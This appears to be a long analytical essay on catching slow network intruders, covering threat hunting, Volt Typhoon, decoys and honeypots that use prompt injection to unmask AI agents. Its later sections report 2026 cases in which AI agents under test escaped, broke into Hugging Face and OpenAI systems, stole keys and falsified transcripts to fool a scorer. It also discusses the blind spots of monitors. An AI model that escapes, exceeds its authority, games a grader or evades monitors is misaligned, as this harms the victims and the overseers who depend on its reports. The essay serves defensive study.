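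A model given only the login record has little more information than the detector had. It could do better with other sources, such as the on-call schedule, which would explain some of the harmless logins that Ho and colleagues describe. More sources also bring new risks. Lazer and colleagues list memory poisoning, in which someone plants false information in an agent's memory, among the dangers of security agents. An agent's remembered verdicts also act as a baseline, so if it once accepts an intruder's login as maintenance, it may use that verdict to dismiss the next one.

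## Threat hunting and decoys

Threat hunters search stored records for evidence of an intruder instead of waiting for alerts from endpoint rules and anomaly detectors. They assume that an intruder is already in the network and has set off no alarm. They can look back over months, so an intruder gains little by leaving long gaps between actions.

### How a hunt works

A hunt starts with a guess about something an intruder would have to do. On a Windows network, for example, servers called domain controllers hold a database of every account, with the passwords in scrambled form. An intruder who copies the database may be able to recover the passwords elsewhere. A hunt for such a theft might go like this:

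1. The analyst forms a hypothesis: an intruder with administrator rights has copied the account database.
2. The analyst works out which records would show it. Windows' database engine makes an entry in the application log when a program creates or opens a copy, so the analyst collects that log from every domain controller.
3. A query covering the past 12 months finds 40 copies.
4. The analyst looks for an explanation for each copy. The backup schedule accounts for 37 and a server replacement for two. The last has no explanation, so the analyst passes it to the incident response team, which checks who made the copy and where that account logged in afterwards.
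5. The analyst writes a rule that raises an alert whenever a program copies the database outside the backup schedule.

The query finds a single copy from eleven months ago as easily as ten copies from yesterday, if the log still exists. The new rule then repeats the search automatically, so the analyst can test another hypothesis.

A threat-hunting hypothesis has to describe an action that is rare in ordinary work. A search for any use of a valid account would return every login.

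### Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon, the Chinese state-sponsored group, shows how hard threat hunting can be. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners disclosed the group's activity in May 2023 in *People's Republic of China State-Sponsored Cyber Actor Living off the Land*, after private companies had found it in networks across US critical infrastructure. After investigating further intrusions, the agencies reported in *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024) that they had seen signs the group had kept access to some victims for at least five years. The victims were mainly in communications, energy, transport and water. The agencies concluded with high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt physical equipment in a crisis, because its choice of targets didn't fit ordinary espionage.

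The group relies on valid accounts and on administration tools already present on the machines, a practice called living off the land, so sensors often have no malicious file to detect. Before an intrusion, the group studies the organization's staff, security measures and normal user behavior. In some cases, it may have avoided using stolen accounts outside working hours. Once it has valid accounts, it does little except explore the network and occasionally copy the account database again. At one organization, it probably took the database from three domain controllers over four years.

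At a water utility, the group reached four servers in nine months, or about one every ten weeks: a file server, a domain controller, a server for managing Oracle databases and a server that controlled virtual machines. The last one was next to the systems that run physical equipment. A detector that counts new destinations, with a baseline of two a day and a threshold of three standard deviations, would take about 230 years to detect an intruder moving at that pace.

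Each of the group's actions could still leave a record. CISA advised organizations to assume that the group had been present for a long time and to search for specific actions, including those in the table. The last column lists typical harmless explanations that an analyst would have to rule out.

| Record | What it may show | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| New copy of the account database | Theft of passwords | Backup |
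| Entry showing that someone cleared the security log | An intruder removing traces | An administrator troubleshooting |
| Logins to one account from two distant places within a short time | Use of stolen credentials | An employee connecting through a VPN |
| System files in a temporary folder | An intruder's working files | Software installation |

CISA found that many organizations had no record of normal activity on their networks, which made it difficult to rule out the harmless explanations. *Joint Guidance Identifying and Mitigating LOTL*, a guide for network defenders that accompanied the advisory, drew partly on test intrusions in which the agencies' own red teams used built-in tools to keep access undetected.

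Because the group usually steals the whole account database, CISA told victims with even one confirmed hit to assume that the group had every password. The agency advised them to disconnect the affected network from the Internet and reset all account passwords.

### Missing records and empty searches

A hunt can only search records that have been kept, and the usual 90-day log covers only about 5 percent of a five-year intrusion. If Volt Typhoon's four moves at the water utility were evenly spread, a 90-day log would have contained one or two of them at any time. CISA recommended the application log for finding copies of the account database partly because its entries stay on a machine longer than those in the security log.

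Frequent hunts can partly make up for keeping logs for only a short time. If an organization keeps records for *R* days and repeats the same search every *H* days, it will see every relevant action as long as *R* is at least *H*. Otherwise it will see a fraction *R*/*H* of them. With 90 days of logs, a yearly hunt covers about a quarter of the year, while a hunt every three months covers nearly all of it.

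This doesn't help with a hypothesis that nobody had thought of at the time. An organization that kept logs for 90 days and first learned of Volt Typhoon's methods from the February 2024 advisory could search back only to November 2023. Long retention is most valuable for testing such hypotheses.

Volt Typhoon also deletes selected logs, so CISA advised organizations to send copies to a central system. In August 2024, CISA (2024) and its international partners published broader guidance on event logging. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2024) says this guidance lists four priorities: an approved logging policy, central access to logs, secure storage that protects them from alteration, and a plan for detecting relevant threats. The Centre also asks manufacturers to include secure logging at no extra charge beyond processing and storage.

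Analysts' time is another limit. If an analyst needs 15 minutes to explain each of the 40 copies in the example, testing one hypothesis takes ten hours. A small team can test few hypotheses this way, and it has to choose them without knowing which intruder it faces.

A hunt that finds nothing is hard to interpret. Suppose the chance that an intruder is present is 10 percent, and the hunt would find an existing intruder 30 percent of the time. If it finds nothing, the chance that an intruder is present falls only to

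(0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9) ≈ 7 percent

If the hunt would succeed 80 percent of the time, the chance falls to about 2 percent. Organizations rarely know which figure is closer to the truth, because they don't learn about the intruders they missed. They can have a red team leave realistic traces and see whether the hunters find them, but this test measures success only against the methods the red team chose.

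### Automated hunting

Language models could make searching much cheaper. Dropbox, for example, recorded about 1.8 million logins a day. If each record takes 50 tokens (the short pieces of text a model processes) and a million tokens cost $1, a model could read them all for $90 a day. Endpoint sensors produce far more records, but an AI agent can query a database instead of reading every entry.

Paying analysts to check the results may cost more than the search. If the model flags one in 10,000 harmless logins, it produces 180 false leads a day. Checking them would take analysts 30 hours at ten minutes each. Continuous hunting is affordable only if the model flags very few harmless logins or can resolve most of the leads without an analyst.

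AI models have done poorly in tests of threat hunting so far. In *Cyber Defense Benchmark*, Chona, Kozlov and Kumar (2026) gave five models databases of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records, based on recordings of 106 attack procedures. The models had to write their own queries and report exactly when malicious events occurred, without any questions to guide them. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly flagged an average of 3.8 percent of the malicious events. No model passed the test, which required finding at least half of the events for every type of intruder goal, such as stealing credentials. Claude Opus 4.6 met that threshold for five of 13 goals, and the other models met it for none.

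The 3.8 percent may understate how useful the models are for threat hunting. As with endpoint detectors, one correct flag may be enough to start an investigation. Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* reports that across more than 880 runs, none of the 11 models passed, but also that each hunt was limited to 50 queries. The 3.8 percent dates from April 2026, and newer models may do better.

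The security company Simbian developed the benchmark, and its chief executive, Ambuj Kumar, is one of the paper's authors. He told SecurityBrief US that the problem was context and system design, not only the quality of the models. He may be right, but Simbian sells software for security teams, so it benefits if customers believe a model alone isn't enough.

Models seem to do better when they start with a lead. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (2025) tested them on questions about attacks recorded in 57 tables of Microsoft security logs, with one piece of evidence as a starting point. The best model scored 0.606 out of 1. The two benchmarks use different scoring, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but following a lead is easier than finding one.

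Another approach is to guide the model through a fixed series of steps, as *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* (2025) does for 30 hunting tasks. However, according to the paper, strict procedures can be too rigid for new kinds of attack.

Models can also help write detection rules, the last step of a hunt. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes a system that turned published threat reports into candidate detection rules with 92 percent precision and 98 percent recall. Such a system can shorten the time between an advisory like CISA's and a working search, but someone else must first discover the intruder's methods.

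Slow intruders are especially hard for a model to catch if it reads only a limited period of data at a time. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) tested whether models could find signs of malicious employees in 51 days of synthetic company records, using a seven-day sliding window. If an intruder moved every ten weeks, no window that short would contain two moves, so the model would have to remember the first move or keep notes on it to connect it to the second.

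### Decoys

Decoys reduce the need to search, because defenders create something that nobody has a legitimate reason to touch. The idea goes back at least to 1986, when Clifford Stoll used bait to track a West German hacker who had broken into Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, as Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) recount. Organizations now use several kinds:

- An unused internal address works like a small Internet telescope inside the organization.
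- A fake account or credential raises an alert when someone tries to log in with it.
- A fake file raises an alert when someone opens or copies it.
- A fake machine, or honeypot, can be a simple imitation of a server or a complete system where defenders can watch what an intruder does.

Unused addresses are very effective at catching intruders who guess addresses. *LLM* (Li, 2026) describes a network controller that marks every probe to an unassigned address as risky. The title refers to a method for moving machines between addresses, not to a language model. The simulated network had eight machines and 256 addresses, so a random probe would reach an unused address 97 percent of the time. Like an Internet telescope, though, unused addresses don't reveal an intruder who already knows its targets' addresses.

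A decoy needs no rate threshold, because one contact is enough to raise an alert. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect almost no false alarms, but some harmless programs, such as backup software and management scanners, contact every machine or file they can find, and a curious employee may open a fake document.

An organization can also use decoys to monitor its own AI agents. If an agent opens a file that has nothing to do with its task, either someone has taken control of it or it has gone beyond its instructions. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest that AI companies could create files that look like model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and raise an alert if an agent reads or moves them.

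### The chance of touching a decoy

Suppose a fraction *f* of everything that looks worth touching is fake, and an intruder chooses *k* items at random. The intruder misses all the decoys with probability of about

(1 − *f*)^*k*

This is the same calculation as for a detector that notices each action with a fixed probability. With *f* = 0.05 and *k* = 20, the formula gives 36 percent. It is approximate because an intruder who never touches the same item twice has slightly fewer real items left after each choice.

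An intruder who knows something about the network doesn't choose at random. Let *w* be the chance of choosing a particular decoy relative to that of choosing a particular real item. The share of touches that land on decoys is then

*f*′ = *wf* / (1 − *f* + *wf*)

The table uses *f* = 0.05.

| Appeal of each decoy (*w*) | Share of touches on decoys | Chance of missing all in 5 touches | In 20 touches |
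|---|---|---|---|
| Three times that of a real item | 13.6% | 48% | 5% |
| Same as a real item | 5% | 77% | 36% |
| One tenth that of a real item | 0.5% | 97% | 90% |
| None | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Knowledge helps the intruder by lowering both *w* and *k*. Volt Typhoon reached four servers at the water utility. Even if 5 percent of the servers had been decoys as attractive as the real ones, it would have had an 81 percent chance of missing them all.

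Defenders can add more decoys. If a network with 1,000 real items added 250 fake ones, decoys would make up 20 percent of the total, and an intruder touching 20 items at random would have about a 1 percent chance of missing them all. But Mittelsteadt and colleagues put the cost of developing and running honeypots at anywhere from a few thousand dollars to millions, and they warn that a poorly isolated honeypot can give an intruder a way into real systems.

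Fake credentials are cheaper and harder to recognize, since an intruder can't test one without using it. Their placement can also make them more attractive. Volt Typhoon copied entire account databases, so it would have taken any fake administrator accounts they contained, but it would have raised an alarm only when it logged in with one. The group also searched login records for particular users, so a fake account would need a plausible login history.

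### Experiments with human attackers

The Tularosa Study tested decoys on professional red teamers, who spent two days attacking identical copies of a simulated network (*Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data*, 2021). The researchers put decoys in some of the networks and told some participants that there might be deception, so there were four groups: decoys only, a warning only, both, and neither.

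Both the decoys and the warning hindered participants' progress toward compromising real machines. Participants who believed there was deception were more likely to become frustrated and to express confusion and self-doubt. So decoys may slow an intruder even without raising an alert, and merely suspecting that there are decoys can have some of the same effect.

*A Descriptive Model for Modelling Attacker Decision-Making in Cyber-Deception* (2025) quotes further results from a thesis by Ferguson-Walter. The group that had decoys but was not warned about them triggered significantly more alerts for scanning, for probing and for touching decoys. This suggests that people who expect decoys are more careful. According to *Incorporating Deception into CyberBattleSim for Autonomous Defense* (2021), unsuspecting intruders touch decoys because most things on a network are real, so people tend to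 assume that everything is, even when they see evidence to the contrary.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite this research for the stronger claim that all 120 red teamers who explored a network with honeypots interacted with them extensively, even after a warning. That number can't include everyone in the Tularosa Study, because two of its four groups had no decoys. The participants had only two days, and Mittelsteadt and colleagues note that attackers under time pressure are less careful, so the results may overstate how well decoys work against a group that can wait for months.

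*Decoys in Cybersecurity* (2021) describes a later experiment in which participants played hackers who had to steal files from web servers on a network of 40 systems. They knew that some of the systems might be fake, and they faced a penalty for attacking a fake system or transferring files from one. The penalty gave them a reason to avoid decoys, which put them closer to the position of an intruder who has much to lose from discovery.

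### Honeypots for AI visitors

Researchers have also put honeypots on the public Internet to find out how often AI agents attack. For *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) set up imitation SSH servers at ten addresses in several countries. To attract visitors, they made the servers easy to find through Shodan and Censys and gave them names that suggested government or defense systems.

Reworr and Volkov's main test was prompt injection, text meant to give a language model new instructions. In the servers' welcome message, command results and some files, they put instructions to run a meaningless command or answer a simple question, such as the name of the first US president. An ordinary attack program would ignore the text, but an AI agent might obey it. A person might too, so the researchers also measured response times. In their laboratory tests, agents usually answered within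 1.7 seconds, faster than a person could read and type.

The honeypot recorded 8,130,731 interactions in about three months and detected eight possible AI agents. In a slightly earlier count, *Hunting for AI Hackers* reported seven possible agents that had passed only the injection test and one that had passed both tests. By early 2026, according to Mittelsteadt and colleagues, the honeypot had recorded more than 21 million connection attempts and 14 possible agents, three of which had passed both tests.

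The first eight million attempts included about one possible agent per million, and the next 13 million about one per two million, but with so few possible agents, the difference could be due to chance. Identification is also uncertain. One visitor obeyed the injected instructions but often took more than ten seconds between commands, so it may have been a slow agent or a person who went along with the request.

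The counts are even weaker evidence about targeted intrusions. The honeypot looked like a badly protected server on the open Internet, so it mostly attracted attackers looking for easy victims. An AI agent with a list of machines at a particular company would have no reason to visit it.

Defenders may also fail to recognize newer models. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) found in *Say Shibboleth* that prompt injection is unreliable against advanced models such as Claude Opus 5, and it can warn an agent that it has entered a trap. Agents can also look for honeypots. Pasquini and colleagues cite a test in which an AI attack tool identified honeypots built with public software in 97 percent of cases when its instructions listed clues, and in 19 percent when they did not. Such instructions could greatly reduce *w* in the earlier formula.

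Pasquini and colleagues built honeypots that collect information from visitors through a normal-looking procedure. One appeared to hold passwords and keys for electrical substations. To get them, a visitor had to name the language model it was using and write several short documents, such as a risk assessment. The researchers then identified the model from the name given or, if that was missing or implausible, from the writing style of the documents.

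In tests of three such traps with 15 models, the agents gave their true name at some point in 89 percent of runs and at least one false name in 32 percent. On the two traps that also collected writing, the combined method identified the right model in 90 to 92 percent of runs.

In a further test, the researchers told six models to hide their identity and gave them a false name to use. The agents used it in 92 percent of runs, so their stated names identified the model correctly only 8 percent of the time, down from 95 percent. Writing style still identified the model correctly 77 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent without the instruction.

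The only visitors in these tests were AI agents that the researchers had sent to attack the honeypots. The results therefore show how well the honeypots can distinguish one model from another, but not how reliably they could detect an AI agent among millions of ordinary bots and people.

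## What AI-run intrusions show about who notices and how

The AI-run intrusions that companies have disclosed since late 2025 are better evidence of how an AI agent behaves inside a particular organization than honeypots on the open Internet, which reveal little about this. Someone noticed each intrusion, and in several cases the people involved have explained how.

### The documented cases

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group linked to China, which it calls GTG-1002, had used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, for reconnaissance and intrusions against about 30 targets. *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)* describes a campaign in which one operator used two AI platforms against nine Mexican government targets over about seven weeks. The company Gambit Security disclosed the campaign after recovering some of the attacker's materials.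 People directed the work in both campaigns.

The security company Sysdig reported a case from May 2026. According to Rogue AI Agent Tracker's *Week ending June 5* (2026), a blog post written by a language model, the intruder got in through an exposed notebook (a web page for running code), collected cloud credentials and used them to reach a store of secrets.

The other cases began in AI companies' own tests. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and took over parts of OpenAI's research network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta later said their models had also hacked real systems during tests. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) dates Anthropic's faulty tests back to April.

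| Case | What the AI did | Who noticed | Signal | Time until noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, 2025 | Reconnaissance and intrusions against about 30 targets | Anthropic, the model's provider | Suspicious use of its service | Unknown |
| Mexican agencies, disclosed February 2026 | Helped one operator attack nine government targets | Gambit Security | Materials recovered from the attacker | Unknown |
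| Sysdig's case, May 2026 | Moved from a notebook to cloud credentials and secrets | Sysdig | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAI's package server, June 2026 | Gained administrator control | OpenAI | A port sweep, later an outage | One day, but OpenAI let the test continue for eight more |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Ran code on 41 workers and entered several clusters | Hugging Face | Related alerts, sorted by a language model | At most about two and a half days after entry |
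| OpenAI's research cluster, July 2026 | Gained administrator control | OpenAI | Unusual identity-related requests | Same day |
| Anthropic's tests, 2026 | Broke into three organizations | Unknown | Unknown | Disclosed at least three months after the earliest faulty tests |
| Meta's tests, 2026 | Broke into real systems | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The port sweep is the only signal in the table that a scan detector from 2004 would have recognized, and responders decided it didn't require stopping the test. The table can't show how often defenders miss an AI agent, because it includes only intrusions that somebody discovered.

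### A weekend at Hugging Face

OpenAI had switched off some of its agents' usual safeguards to measure their full ability on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws. The agents escaped from the test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Both companies believe the agents were trying to get the test's solutions, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scorer worked.

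Hugging Face could have seen little of the agents' activity on the first two days, July 9 and 10. The agents were working from a machine they had taken over elsewhere that had no direct network path to Hugging Face's cluster, according to the technical timeline Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*.

The agents got in on Saturday, July 11. Hugging Face's automated workers process uploaded datasets, and a malicious dataset caused one to disclose files containing credentials. Later that day the agents made workers run commands. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) gives the times of the next steps. By 19:53 UTC the agents had full control of a machine that ran workers, and they extended this to eleven machines. At 21:23 they used a stolen key to connect one of these machines to the company's private network. At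 22:43 a stolen credential gave them administrator rights over several clusters, because a shared account had far too much access.

On Sunday the agents used another key to reach 181 devices on the private network. On Monday they opened a draft change to Hugging Face's source code. The security team then cut off network access, and the last recovered action was at 14:14 UTC.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) reports that the company discovered the intrusion through several related alerts rather than any single one. The company uses a language model to separate real signals from routine noise in its security records.

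Other tools had also produced signals during the intrusion. According to noze, these included a monitor of running programs and the system that collects security records from across the company. Nobody raised the severity of the alerts enough, so the signals were not combined in time. *17,000 個動作，為什麼沒叫醒值班工程師？* (knightmare, 2026), a personal blog post, adds that the tools had connected some of the signals but the warning did not reach the engineer on call.

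These accounts are consistent if software had linked some of the events before a person acted on them. Hugging Face's fixes to its alerting also suggest this, since an urgent signal now pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

Paging a responder quickly could have made a large difference. In OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent's reasoning gives 17:24 as the time of the first command on a Hugging Face worker. If that time is also in UTC, a responder paged at once would have had about two and a half hours before the agents controlled a whole machine, and more than five before they controlled the clusters.

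Language models also helped Hugging Face's investigators reconstruct more than 17,000 events in hours instead of the days they would have expected. The agents had encoded much of their traffic, and a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. The investigators found the rest after reproducing the agents' encryption key.

### The earlier alerts at OpenAI

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent exchanging messages through Artifactory, a server that supplied software packages to the tests, even though the agents were supposed to work separately. The team also saw agents reach the Internet when they should not have been able to.

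According to OpenAI's technical report, agents gained administrator control of the server on June 26. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a scan of many ports. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym test and found that the agents were using the server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.

The agents then kept the server so busy that it failed on July 4. An alert the next day led responders to an unauthorized user account and other signs of a takeover. OpenAI took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials, but it resumed cyber tests on July 7. The agents had Internet access again on July 8.

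The port-sweep alert was correct, but the sweep had a plausible harmless explanation. Responders expect attacks during a test of hacking ability, just as they expect a backup program to copy files. They needed to know whether the sweep stayed within the limits of the test, and they could have checked this against a list of permitted destinations.

Different people also held different pieces of the evidence. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know the agents had built a message board or understand why it mattered. They treated the incident as a server compromise and rebuilt the server, but the agents found another way to exchange messages on it.

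OpenAI did not suspect its own agents even after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion. On July 17, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its data was affected. Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual identity-related requests from accounts associated with the package server. Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to replace them. OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible when Hugging Face said it had already revoked those credentials because of the intrusion (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

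The July 19 alert came 11 days after the agents regained Internet access and 54 days after they first got it. According to Axios, the agents also read 956 secrets stored at OpenAI, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors, so the tool might not have remained trustworthy in a longer intrusion.

### One action every 22 seconds

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, a replay of the incident, counts 17,613 recovered actions. They began at 02:28 UTC on July 9 and ended at 14:14 UTC on July 13, which is about 107.8 hours. The average rate was therefore

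17,613 / 107.8 ≈ 163 actions an hour

or one every 22 seconds. The virus throttle permits one new destination a second, so the agents would have stayed far below its limit even if every action had contacted a new machine. A single computer infected with Code Red sent as many probes in 27 minutes as the agents took recovered actions in four and a half days.

The actions were unevenly spread. The table uses the daily counts that noze reports.

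| Day | Recovered actions | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| July 9, from 02:28 | 3,779 | 21 seconds |
| July 10 | 1,135 | 76 seconds |
| July 11 | 7,677 | 11 seconds |
| July 12 | 3,892 | 22 seconds |
| July 13, until 14:14 | 1,130 | 45 seconds |

Averages can hide short bursts. If half of Saturday's actions had fallen within one hour, that hour would have averaged slightly more than one action a second. The throttle could then have responded, but only if nearly every action had come from the same computer and contacted a new machine.

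The real rate of new contacts inside Hugging Face was probably much lower than the average suggests. The 4,914 actions on the first two days came before the agents entered its infrastructure, and many later actions took place elsewhere or were commands run on machines the agents already controlled. But the count includes only the actions that investigators recovered. Wijk and colleagues found that about 700 agents took part in the attack. They estimate that roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files over their message board at OpenAI, where Hugging Face's sensors could not record them.

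The most frequent traffic went to a public Hugging Face dataset. According to OpenAI's report, a script on compromised workers checked it for new commands every five seconds. One worker running the script for a full day would have made 17,280 checks, almost as many as all the recovered actions. The throttle would have counted the dataset's server as at most one new destination, and a scan detector would have recorded successful connections.

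The agents also had little need to guess addresses inside Hugging Face. For example, an access management tool gave them a list of about 54 clusters. Many of their attempts still failed, but Threshold Random Walk does not measure that kind of failure. It counts a connection as a success if the server completes the TCP handshake, even if the server then refuses the request because the account lacks permission.

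Those refusals are evidence of a search for permissions rather than machines. An intruder who knows where every machine is may still have to find out what each stolen credential can do. Elastic lists rules that flag forbidden requests to the software managing a cluster. A detector could also count refusals for each account, as older detectors counted failed connections for each address, but it would miss an intruder who already knew the permissions.

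The agents gave detectors that judge single actions many more chances. They took 12,699 recovered actions from July 11 onward. Suppose sensors could observe only a tenth of these, and each had an independent chance of one in 1,000 of raising a useful alert. The probability of no alert at all would be

0.999^1,270 ≈ 28 percent

If an intruder took only 20 actions, sensors would observe about two of them, and the intruder would escape notice 99.8 percent of the time. Real misses tend to occur together, so the 28 percent figure is too low, but it would still be far below 99.8 percent if corrected. Hugging Face's success against a busy intruder is therefore weak evidence that it would have caught a quiet one.

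The volume also made the defenders' work harder. In passages that skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company says that most actions led nowhere and that the successful path was hidden among thousands of failed attempts. With fewer failures, the intrusion would have produced fewer alerts, and analysts would have had less to sort through once they knew where to look.

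### Did the agents try to stay hidden?

These agents were slower than worms but still busy and often careless. They overloaded a server at OpenAI, and Elastic notes that they left encryption keys behind and searched for terms that revealed their interest in a benchmark. Some of their behavior looks more careful. The attack slowed on July 10, and a Hugging Face employee who helped write the timeline told Fortune (2026) that the agent was working out what it could do and behaved somewhat cautiously.

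The agents made a much clearer effort to deceive the test's scorer. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained improperly, a check OpenAI had not implemented. The agents researched ways to change or delete the transcripts, and about 7 percent of those examined contained some falsified entries.

So the agents did hide their actions from something they expected to count against them. They had no comparable reason to avoid Hugging Face's alerts, which did not affect their score. An agent with different instructions might try just as hard to stay below a defender's thresholds, but this incident doesn't show how well it would succeed.

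### Reasons to hurry and reasons to wait

Agents have a limited time to finish a test. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs ended early on July 12. The agents also pressured each other. OpenAI describes one that hesitated to run unauthorized code at Hugging Face until another set a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead.

Running costs are another limit, but they depend more on how much an agent reasons than on how many days the intrusion lasts, because a waiting agent doesn't need to generate text. Software also doesn't get tired or lose interest, so months of waiting may cost an attacker less with an agent than with a human team. Hugging Face similarly warns that such agents lower the cost of a "broad, patient, multi-stage campaign".

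Credentials that expire force a slow intruder to stay active. If a stolen credential lasts six hours, the intruder must renew it four times a day, or 120 times in a month, and each renewal may leave a record. The agents at both Hugging Face and OpenAI avoided this by stealing signing keys, which let them create valid credentials themselves. Short lifetimes therefore work best if the signing key is stored where a compromised worker can't read it.

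An intruder who waits also gives defenders time to repair their systems. When OpenAI rebuilt the package server, it destroyed the first message board and closed one route to administrator access. An intruder who had planned to use that route a week later would have had to find another.

But an intrusion can last longer than any one agent. On July 13, agents obtained a signing key at OpenAI. Six days later, agents running a different model found key material and code that the earlier activity had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access. The delay was not deliberate, and other agents remained active during it, but a detector that links events only within 24 hours would not have connected the theft to the later use.

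The purpose of an intrusion probably matters most. An agent trying to pass a test benefits from speed, and so does a criminal who wants to be paid quickly. Someone who wants lasting access to a power company, as Volt Typhoon apparently does, would lose more from an alert than from a delay. No case in the table involves an agent known to have moved slowly to avoid detection.

This limits the value of some advice that came out of the incident. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends watching for machine identities that behave like a very fast, tireless human. That would help against agents like OpenAI's, but an agent could also work slowly, and then its identity might stand out only because of what it accessed.

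### What a cyber range would need to measure

Patient agents can also be studied on cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent tries to reach a goal through a series of machines. Organizations such as the UK AI Security Institute test models this way. If a range has no active defenders and the agent loses no points for setting off alerts, a high completion rate shows that the agent can find a way through the network, but not that it could do so unnoticed.

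Suppose one agent completes six of ten runs on an undefended range, but in five of those six it sets off an alert that would have led a defender to isolate its machine in time. It would succeed only once in ten runs against that defender. Another agent completes three of ten runs and sets off such an alert in one of them, so it would succeed twice. The second agent is the greater danger to a well-defended company, even though it scores lower on the undefended range.

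The number of alerts on such a range wouldn't show how well an agent could hide either. An agent that isn't penalized for triggering alerts has no reason to avoid them, so it may trigger more than it would if it were trying to hide. In a fairer test, the agent would be told that alerts count against it, and it would have harmless activity to blend into and enough simulated time to move slowly. The results would also include false alarms, because a defender could stop every attack by isolating every machine.

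ExploitGym shows how strongly a test's design can affect agents' behavior. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among these 198. Many agents persisted because they had no acceptable way to give up, so we can't assume that agents in other situations would make the same amount of noise.

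### What the model's provider can observe

GTG-1002 is the only case in the table where a provider is known to have discovered outsiders misusing its model. A provider sees different evidence than the victims do. If an agent acts once a day against each of 30 organizations, each victim can record one action a day, while the provider handles the requests behind all 30. The provider also receives the instructions and the text the model writes, which may reveal a purpose that network traffic does not.

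OpenAI's agents often stated explicitly in their reasoning what they were doing. One wrote that they were attacking Hugging Face with a leaked credential and that this was "arguably unauthorized". A monitor able to interpret that sentence could have raised an alarm as soon as it appeared, however slowly the agent was working. OpenAI now plans to invest more in chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

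OpenAI also argues that the monitoring it uses for its public products would have identified the incident as unsafe. That is plausible, but the company made this judgment after the event, and these safeguards were not running in the tests. OpenAI improved the monitors for its later analysis using what investigators had learned, so the monitors' results don't show how well they would detect something unfamiliar. The falsified transcript entries are another reason to check an agent's record against independent logs.

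Provider monitoring also produces false alarms. When Hugging Face asked commercial models to analyze the attack, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the material contained real attack commands. An intruder and an investigator can submit the same text. Providers could give approved responders different access, but would need to verify those responders before an emergency.

A provider also sees only what passes through its own service. The Mexican campaign used two platforms, so each provider probably had only part of the evidence. Victims see the attack but may not be able to trace it to a provider. On July 16, Hugging Face did not know which model the attacker had used, or even whether the attacker was using a provider's service.

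If the attacker runs the model on their own hardware, no provider receives the requests. When Hugging Face switched its investigation to GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, it ran the model itself and none of the attack data left its network. An intruder who did the same would have the same privacy. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to soon have abilities comparable to those of the agents in the July incident. Provider monitoring may therefore cover a smaller share of capable agents over time.

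Other companies may still see part of a self-hosted agent's activity. OpenAI's agents stored tools and stolen files in public places, and a security company's routine monitoring found two of these collections during the incident. According to SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, the company cataloged 544 items and retrieved 510, with upload times covering less than nine hours of the campaign. The monitoring would have worked with any model, but only because the agents left the files where anyone could read them.
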